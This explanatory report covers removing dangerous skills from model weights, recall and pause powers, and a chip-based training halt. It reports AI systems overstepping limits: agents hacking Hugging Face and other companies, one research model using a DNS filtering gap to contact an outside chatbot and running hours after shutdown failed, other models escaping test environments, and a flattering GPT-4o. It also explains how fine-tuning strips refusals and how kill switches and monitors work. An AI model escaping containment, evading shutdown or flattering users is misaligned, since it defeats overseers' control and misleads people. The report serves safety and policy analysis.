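A developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, but it wouldn't need to if the dangerous skill were missing from the weights, because every copy would lack it too. Developers have tried several ways of removing a skill from the weights, but most of them leave it in place.

| Method | What the developer changes | What happens to the skill |
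|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How the model responds to certain requests | It stays, but the model declines to use it |
| Safety classifier | Nothing in the model; a separate system checks the traffic | It stays, but the provider blocks requests for it |
| Unlearning | The weights, after training | Most of it stays, but ordinary questions no longer bring it out |
| Tamper-resistant safeguards | The weights, in a way meant to outlast fine-tuning | Most of it stays, but it takes more work to bring out |
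| Data filtering | The material the model learns from | Much of it never forms, but the model can learn it later |

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples and rewarding it for declining them. This changes the weights, but it mainly affects when the model uses what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites an argument that such training often puts a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. If so, someone with the weights only has to remove the wrapper, which should be much easier than teaching the model the skill.

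Experience with open-weight models supports this. According to *TamperBench* (2026), which tests how well safeguards survive changes to a model, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models without their guardrails. Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025.

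Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model was no more dangerous than others already available. This test is more informative than checking whether the original version refuses them. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

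A safety classifier, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, doesn't change the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a detector that needs little compute reads the model's internal activity during each conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a more careful second stage. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get the protected model to answer eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. No single jailbreak made it answer all eight in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

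The researchers work for Anthropic and were testing their own system. They disclose that experts outside the official testing programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version. Still, the classifier is probably the best protection available for a hosted model. It does little for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the weights can leave the classifier out.

### What unlearning leaves behind

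Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself. In one common method, developers reverse normal training on text about the unwanted subject, so that the model gets worse at predicting that text. They also train the model normally on other text to protect its remaining abilities. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's internal response to the subject towards random noise. After either method, the model does badly on questions about the subject, but a low score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has stopped expressing it.

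Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

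$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another and divided them into five groups. They applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Since the retraining could not have taught the model the fifth group, correct answers beyond lucky guesses had to come from knowledge still in the weights. They also retrained the original model in the same way and calculated

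$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. That is far more than guessing would produce, but it doesn't mean that 88% of the knowledge survived, because a model that knew nothing would still guess some of the multiple-choice answers correctly.

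That result applies to facts the model learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Deeb and Roger also taught the model some invented birthdays shortly before trying to remove them, and for two of the three unlearning methods the recovery rate was below 35%. Unlearning may therefore really remove some of what a model learned recently, so researchers who test a method on newly taught facts may overrate it.

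The test can detect remaining knowledge but can't prove that none is left, since another technique might recover it. It also works only for separate facts. A skill such as coding doesn't divide neatly into independent pieces, and the same is presumably true of hacking.

Newer methods have had mixed results. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces a method and reports that neither this method nor the older ones tested withstood fine-tuning on related material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that most methods alter only the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, which further training easily restores. Its own method also alters weaker patterns, and those changes largely survived further training.

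Even fragile unlearning can be useful for a hosted model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* suggests that if a provider lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, the provider can reapply the unlearning afterwards with little compute.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers design safeguards assuming that an attacker will have the model's weights. Circuit breaking trains a model so that dangerous text no longer produces the internal activity it used to, which should disrupt how the model handles the subject. In latent adversarial training, the developer alters the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to avoid that behaviour despite the interference.

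*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that modest amounts of fine-tuning can consistently undo existing techniques of this kind. Deeb and Roger applied their test to a model with another such safeguard and recovered about as much knowledge as the original model had.

A safeguard could still be worthwhile if it made the skill hard to restore. But Tse and colleagues point out that someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can share the altered version, so restoring the skill would have to be hard enough to deter the most capable attacker rather than the average one.

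### Leaving the material out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge during training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on all the text, and others on a version without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. For safety, they tested the models on fairly harmless knowledge related to the dangerous kind.

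The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second AI model to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the unwanted biology, they scored no better than chance when judging each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could compare the options, perhaps because multiple-choice tests contain clues. In the original version of this test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%.

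The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also failed to restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

This was a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to reverse the filtering would cost less than $100.

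O'Brien, Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is not a major obstacle, but they think finding suitable text might be. The text collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This difficulty would probably stop many amateurs, but not a well-funded group or anyone who obtained an existing collection.

### Results from 2026

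Several studies this year have made filtering more precise or harder to reverse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless example of unwanted knowledge, while preserving biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the result matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both effects grew as the models got larger.

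Filtering normally produces one model, which lacks the filtered knowledge for vaccine researchers and terrorists alike. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead trained a model with detachable parts, each containing most of the model's knowledge of one sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. In models with up to 5 billion weights, detaching a part removed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. A developer could perhaps publish the weights without the sensitive parts and offer the complete model only to vetted users on its own servers.

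In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with a form of unlearning. Its method trains a model on filtered text, but at regular intervals also uses some of the removed documents to push the model away from the unwanted knowledge. Restoring medical knowledge took three times as much text as after filtering alone in the smallest model, and 20 times as much in a model with about 1 billion weights. Even the 20-fold amount was only about 0.01% of the text in that model's original training.

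Two studies from October are less encouraging. In one, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn patterns in proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. The models got worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at others, and the larger models lost the most. But restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model, and most of the necessary data are public.

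*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether filtering slows relearning. It proves that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it very quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse under different conditions. Their runs were much shorter than the original ones, so they don't settle how the models would compare in a long attack. But the *Deep Ignorance* result is now weaker evidence that filtering itself makes a skill hard to restore.

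None of these results comes from a frontier model. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. It is also unclear whether removed capabilities are harder to restore in larger models. The larger protein models took more training to restore, even as a share of their original training, but Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed proportionally less.

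### Where filtering falls short

Developers have to filter data before training. A developer that discovers a dangerous skill in a finished model has to train a new model, which Anthropic could not have done for Fable 5 in 19 days. The developer also has to know in advance which material to leave out.

Filtering training data seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, according to Bengio and colleagues. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can produce abuse without any particular knowledge. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it.

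Hacking ability may be hard to remove because it builds on ordinary programming, which developers want to keep. Roland and colleagues separated out cybersecurity research papers, but they measured how well their model predicted such text, not whether it could break into computer systems. Moonshot says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but outsiders would need to fine-tune the model to find out how much of that ability is really gone.

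Related knowledge can also help a model make up for what was filtered out of its training data. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model further on data about non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, the model closed between a third and two-thirds of its original gap on tests involving viruses. An open-weight model may also have latent capabilities that later training methods could bring out.

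A user can supply knowledge that a model lacks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. The researchers reply that a person could use the same search tool, so the model would add little. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining many sources. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack.

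A provider that hosts a filtered model could use this weakness by connecting the model to a library of sensitive material that only trusted users can access.

Whichever method a developer uses, releasing a safer version leaves existing copies of the old one unchanged. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that other researchers could compare them. This was reasonable because all of the models are weak by current standards. If a frontier developer released a filtered model after an unfiltered one, attackers could use the earlier release.

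## Who can order a recall or a pause, and whom does the order reach?

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, and a government can sometimes force the developer to do so. Neither has much power over someone who has already downloaded the weights.

### What a developer can do alone

A developer that hosts its own model has many options short of switching it off. It can block individual users, or it can limit access to an approved list, which is roughly how Anthropic brought back Mythos 5 in June. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest reducing how much text the model can handle at once, ending sessions after a set number of prompts, and preventing the model from using other software or setting itself new goals.

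In one invented case, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour, and people discover that the higher limit makes the model practical as an autonomous agent. Opposition forces then use it to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. That seems proportionate, because ordinary users keep the model and lose only the extra volume.

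In another case, the weights of a rival's model leak, and attackers use that model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping its own model online for trusted customers, but the attackers might break into those customers' accounts, so it shuts the model off for everyone. The shutdown does not affect the leaked model, which attackers can still use against other companies.

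O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what would trigger a restriction, who has the authority to order it and what customers will use instead. They also advise care when partner companies have access to the weights. Fable 5, for example, was available through other companies' clouds, so a complete shutdown had to cover those too.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused its own work several times this year. In July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face, in an incident that involved compromised accounts on four services. In response, OpenAI halted research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then let jobs resume as it secured them. It described these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial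 and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability. In its Preparedness Framework, a published safety policy, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out that the promise is voluntary, although EU law requires frontier developers to have a policy of this kind. OpenAI slowed down rather than stopping, continuing some Astra training under stricter security while keeping many other jobs paused. OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached the critical level and when the safeguards are good enough.

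A second pause followed a containment failure. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

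OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI will not resume training the model that had escaped and plans to start a new run instead.

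In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs quickly. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the process. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, all the jobs it covers lose permission to run.

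This would have saved most of the two and a half hours in September, but the 35 seconds start only when someone, or the monitoring system, decides to stop the job. In August, OpenAI was aiming to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had to pause the job unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Control Room can pause some jobs without waiting for staff, so the total delay may now be shorter. An agent can still do a lot of damage in a few minutes, and stopping it does not undo its actions or retrieve files it has copied elsewhere.

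Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate means of taking its public services offline, but neither gives it control over a competitor's models. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a company that stops for safety will lose ground to one that does not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development so that safeguards can catch up, and Altman backed him. TechSpot reports that this has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies may want a government's order, or at least its permission, before they pause together.

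### The European recall power

The EU has the most explicit legal power to recall a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it when "necessary and appropriate" (European Commission's *Article 93*). A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

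The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three powers of the Commission's AI Office that are meant to escalate: it can demand documents, then test the model itself, then request measures such as a recall. Article 93 does not fully require this order. The Commission needs an evaluation that has raised serious concern before it asks for safeguards against a systemic risk, but not before it requests a recall. It might therefore be able to act quickly in an emergency, though a provider would probably challenge a recall requested without an evaluation.

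The European Commission has moved gradually so far. It calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice". Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Asked on 11 September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. There is no public sign that the Commission has requested one.

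Staffing may be one reason for caution. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a report recommending at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. The law is also uncertain. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. One likely difficulty is that the rules apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and a research model may never have left the company.

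According to European Commission guidance, the same rules apply to foreign providers and to models offered free of charge. They would therefore apply to Moonshot if it placed Kimi K3 on the EU market, although a fine matters less to a company with few sales or assets there. A more basic problem is that Moonshot could not disable copies that other people hold. It is also unclear what would count as a recall of published weights, because the Act defines "recall" for AI systems, while Article 93 uses the term for models.

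### American powers

The United States has no general law for recalling AI models, so officials have used laws written for other purposes. The export-control order of June 2026 took effect within hours, while the European procedure would probably take much longer. The order would not have worked on an open-weight model, because export rules have traditionally exempted published software and technology. Those rules also restrict only what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so they would not stop Americans from running a model within the United States.

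An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of frontier models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that little is known about the programme but it apparently excludes open-weight models. He considers it voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. That is a fair reading after what happened to Anthropic, but the threat is much weaker against a company that has already published its weights.

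Consumer-protection law can require a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case accusing Everalbum of misleading users of its photo app about face recognition and about keeping pictures from closed accounts. Everalbum had to delete those pictures and the face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the algorithms it had developed from improperly collected images, and also to tell third parties to delete theirs.

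An FTC order to delete a model removes the model, which deleting a dataset does not. But the FTC must show that the company broke the law, or get the company to accept that it did, and the violation is usually in how it collected data or described its product. A model can be dangerous without any such violation. An order also reaches other holders of the model mainly through the company, so it would be of little use when the company doesn't know who they are. The TAKE IT DOWN Act binds platforms directly, but it requires them to remove images, not the models that made them.

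The table shows whom these powers affect.

| Power | Provider | Clouds and file hosts | Business customers | Private downloaders | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own controls | Yes | Through contracts | Lose hosted access | No | No |
| EU request under Article 93 | Yes | Only if they are also the provider | Lose hosted access | No | Yes, if they place the model on the EU market |
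| US export order, as used in June | Yes | Stop offering the provider's model | Lose hosted access | No | Generally not |
| US voluntary review | If it takes part | No | No | No | Apparently not for open weights |
| FTC deletion order | If it broke the law | If it must instruct them | If it must instruct them | No | If US law can reach them |

A government could make it illegal to keep a model. In February 2025 Britain announced plans to do this for AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Such a law gives people a reason to delete their copies and lets the police act against those who don't, but only if the police find the copies. A ban is easier to justify for a tool with no lawful purpose than for a general-purpose model that thousands of companies use.

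### What Congress might add

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). As introduced, the bill would let the responsible secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. Suspending deployment of a hosted model would in effect withdraw it, and the secretary would not need to present the order as an export matter.

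Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two rival proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and they differ in how much authority they would add over models that have already been released.

Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the power to block a model would matter more than any rule the developer had to follow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Such approval would do least for a model people already have, but an order can hold back every copy of an open-weight model only before its release.

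The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would continue after release, and a developer of open weights could not limit it by switching the model off, so the rule might discourage some companies from publishing weights. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If open-weight models keep trailing the leading hosted models by four to seven months, they could match today's hosted models in less than half that time.

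### The fight over open weights

In the summer of 2026, some officials in the Trump administration suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association led a campaign against the restrictions. MacCarthy thinks the campaign helped to get open-weight models excluded from the government's review. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models because it sells chips to people who run them, but the models do benefit businesses, which can adapt them to their own work and run them without depending on the developer.

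MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea. He wants the government to test both open-weight and hosted models and ban those that fail. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to require less thorough testing of Meta for that version. If anything, there is a case for more testing, because Meta could not withdraw it if someone later found a similar fault.

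One objection is that testing an open-weight model is pointless when anyone can strip out its safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from hosted models, by fine-tuning or distillation. This comparison understates the difference, since the provider of a hosted model can close a customer's account or stop offering fine-tuning. A better reply might be that the government should test what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards.

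The main disagreement is whether anyone could enforce a ban. Tony Peng, a journalist MacCarthy quotes, writes that once developers publish weights, "they are shared globally in minutes". In his view, a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the model anyway. MacCarthy answers that people need somewhere to download a model and machines to run it on, and that American law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. MacCarthy argues that a ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary companies would not want it.

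Banks and hospitals would probably drop an illegal model at once, but someone planning an attack could keep an existing copy or get one through BitTorrent, as people did with LLaMA. MacCarthy therefore goes too far when he writes that bad actors would have to use a site like Hugging Face or a big cloud company. His argument works better for models as large as Kimi K3, which most people can run only with a cloud company's help. Even then, the company may not know which models customers run on rented machines, though it knows which ones it sells as a ready-made service.

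A ban's usefulness therefore depends on what makes the model dangerous. If its agents break into other companies' systems during ordinary work, most of the danger comes from lawful users, and a ban would remove most of it if they obeyed. This problem is not limited to hosted models, since Kimi K3 reportedly escaped its test environment. If the danger is a deliberate attack with a biological weapon, stopping lawful users from using the model achieves little and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

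MacCarthy compares a ban to laws against guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images. The comparison with guns is weak because nobody can copy a gun in minutes. The other two are closer because they concern files, but British blocks on piracy sites reduced piracy without ending it, which suggests a ban would also be only partly effective. Companies that lost an open-weight model would have legal alternatives, although they might have to pay more and give up control over their data.

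He concedes that American law cannot easily reach foreign hosts and developers. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, and making safety testing a condition of access to the American market. That would give Chinese developers a reason to comply before they publish.

### Constitutional limits

A US order against publishing or hosting weights would also raise a First Amendment question, because American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing for encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The ruling has limited force because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed the rules.

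In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order barring a website from posting or linking to a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted the order because it targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Model weights look more like that program. Programmers read source code to learn from it, but hardly anyone reads billions of weights, and a government would be restricting them for what they enable a computer to do. Developers could reply that researchers study weights and that choosing how to train a model involves expression. No appeals court seems to have ruled on this question.

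The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the closest precedent for restricting a model through the companies that host it. Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok while a Chinese company controlled it, but set no penalty for users. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law anyway, relying on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China. That reasoning applies less clearly to open weights, because someone who runs Kimi K3 on their own machine need not send Moonshot any data. The government would have to justify a ban by the harm the model could do.

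A Chinese developer working outside the United States probably could not claim First Amendment rights, but Americans who wanted its model might be able to. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda.

American courts are especially suspicious of orders that prevent publication in advance. If they treated weights as speech, a licensing rule like the one in the MONITOR Act could be hard to defend for open-weight models. An order to stop serving a hosted model would probably be easier to defend as regulation of a commercial service, though the provider and its users might argue that the model's answers are speech too.

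## What would make a rollback plan hold?

An order to withdraw a model does little if the capability remains available in copies or other models that the order doesn't affect. A rollback's effectiveness therefore depends mostly on who holds the weights and whether other models can do the same dangerous task.

### Four situations

| Situation | What a rollback can achieve | How soon it weakens | Who must cooperate |
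|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with no close substitute | Ends almost all use within hours | Over months, as other developers catch up | The provider and any cloud companies that run the model |
| Hosted model with substitutes | Ends use of that model but not of the capability | Within hours or days, as users switch | Every provider of a similar model, and everyone who holds an open-weight one |
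| Open-weight release | Puts off casual users and law-abiding companies | Within days, once copies reappear | File hosts, cloud companies and an unknown number of downloaders |
| Leaked weights | Keeps the model out of lawful businesses and may slow its spread | Within days if someone posts the files; hard to tell if a thief keeps them private | File hosts, cloud companies, the police and whoever has the files |

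These timings are rough because each comes from only a few cases. A rollback is most likely to hold for a hosted model with no close substitute, since the provider can end its use and nobody else can restore it. In hacking ability, open-weight models have been about four to seven months behind the leading hosted models, so withdrawing a model might keep its capability out of use for about that long, or longer if the model was a big jump ahead. Another company's hosted model might match it sooner, but a government could order that company to withdraw its model too.

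A model can have close substitutes for one task but not for another. Fable 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2 at preparing business documents, but Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the hacking work that had alarmed the government. Rollback planners should therefore compare models on the dangerous task rather than on overall quality.

Substitutes help when the problem is a fault in one model. Users of the flattering GPT-4o could go back to an older version that did the same work with less flattery. But if a model is rolled back because it helps people attack computers, every other model that can do so weakens the rollback. All the providers would have to act together, and even then some people would have open-weight models on their own machines.

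After an open-weight release, a rollback's effect on casual users and law-abiding companies may last longer if the model is very large, because most people need a cloud company to run it.

Leaked weights differ because nobody has a licence to share them, so hosts have a clear reason to delete them. But a thief may never post the files. A government that stole a model would probably keep it for its own use, leaving nothing to take down. The developer should also be cautious about switching off its own hosted version after a leak, since that could deprive defenders of the model while the thief keeps using it.

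### A halt enforced through chips

A more ambitious plan would stop everyone from training more capable models, so that no substitute could appear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty with commentary by four researchers at MIRI. They fear that superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and the halt might last for decades.

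The draft limits how many calculations a developer may use in training. It measures groups of chips against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | What the draft would do |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than $10^{24}$ calculations | Ban it |
| Training a new model with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ calculations | Require approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and allow only listed methods |
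| Training a new model with fewer than $10^{22}$ calculations | Leave it alone |
| Further training of an existing model | Ban it above $10^{23}$ calculations, and otherwise apply the rules for new models |
| Keeping a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Require the owner to keep them in a registered, monitored facility |
| Running an existing model | Allow it |

Each country would have 120 days to find and register its larger groups of chips and move them into monitored facilities. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Tracking them seems feasible because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed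 to produce them.

The limit of 16 chips fits the training limits. In realistic use an H100 does about $10^{15}$ calculations a second, so the time that 16 of them need to reach the ban is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times10^{15}}\approx 6\times10^{7}\text{ seconds}$$

or about two years. They would reach the lower limit of $10^{22}$ in a week. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident.

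Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. The draft suggests using cameras, measuring power use, and rerunning some of an owner's declared work to see whether the results match. Slow connections between chips could also help, because training moves much more data between them than running a finished model does. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

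### What happens to existing models

The draft agreement calls for a pause rather than a rollback. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ calculations, and many of those models had open weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them, so the draft limits only how much more training they may receive. Kimi K3 would keep its current capabilities under the agreement.

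The chip register might nevertheless make a recall easier to enforce. An unregistered group of chips could have at most 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Kimi K3 needs about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and 1,400 even at half a byte. Anyone running it entirely on AI chips would therefore need a registered facility, where inspectors could look for it. But people could still run Kimi K3 slowly by keeping part of it in ordinary computer memory, and DeepSeek-R1 would fit within the limit.

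Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous simply to run. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to check what people use models for, which is harder and more invasive than checking for training. Models may be close to that point in hacking. In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards off, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The test designers had not planted a way into the network.

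### Why the draft also restricts research

Limits on chips would gradually stop working if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given capability threefold each year. To hold capability at the same level, a regulator would have to reduce the 16-chip limit at the same rate. After three years it would be

$$\frac{16}{3^3}\approx 0.6$$

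of an H100. At tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the limit would fall below one chip within two years. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. A single discovery could also bring the danger forward with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone was worth about two years of normal progress.

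*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes a similar treaty that would let an international agency lower the computing limit as algorithms improved. Lowering the limit would work for a while in large data centres, but it wouldn't solve the problem of home computers.

The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on better AI chips, and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations.

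Keeping research ideas from spreading is probably the weakest part of the plan. Ideas are harder to inspect than chips because researchers carry them in their heads, and unpublished methods already spread when people change jobs. American law is another obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that secrecy rules for AI research would count as a restraint on speech before publication. American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. The best precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear research secret from the moment someone does it, but courts have never settled whether it can apply to private researchers.

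### What small-scale use would escape

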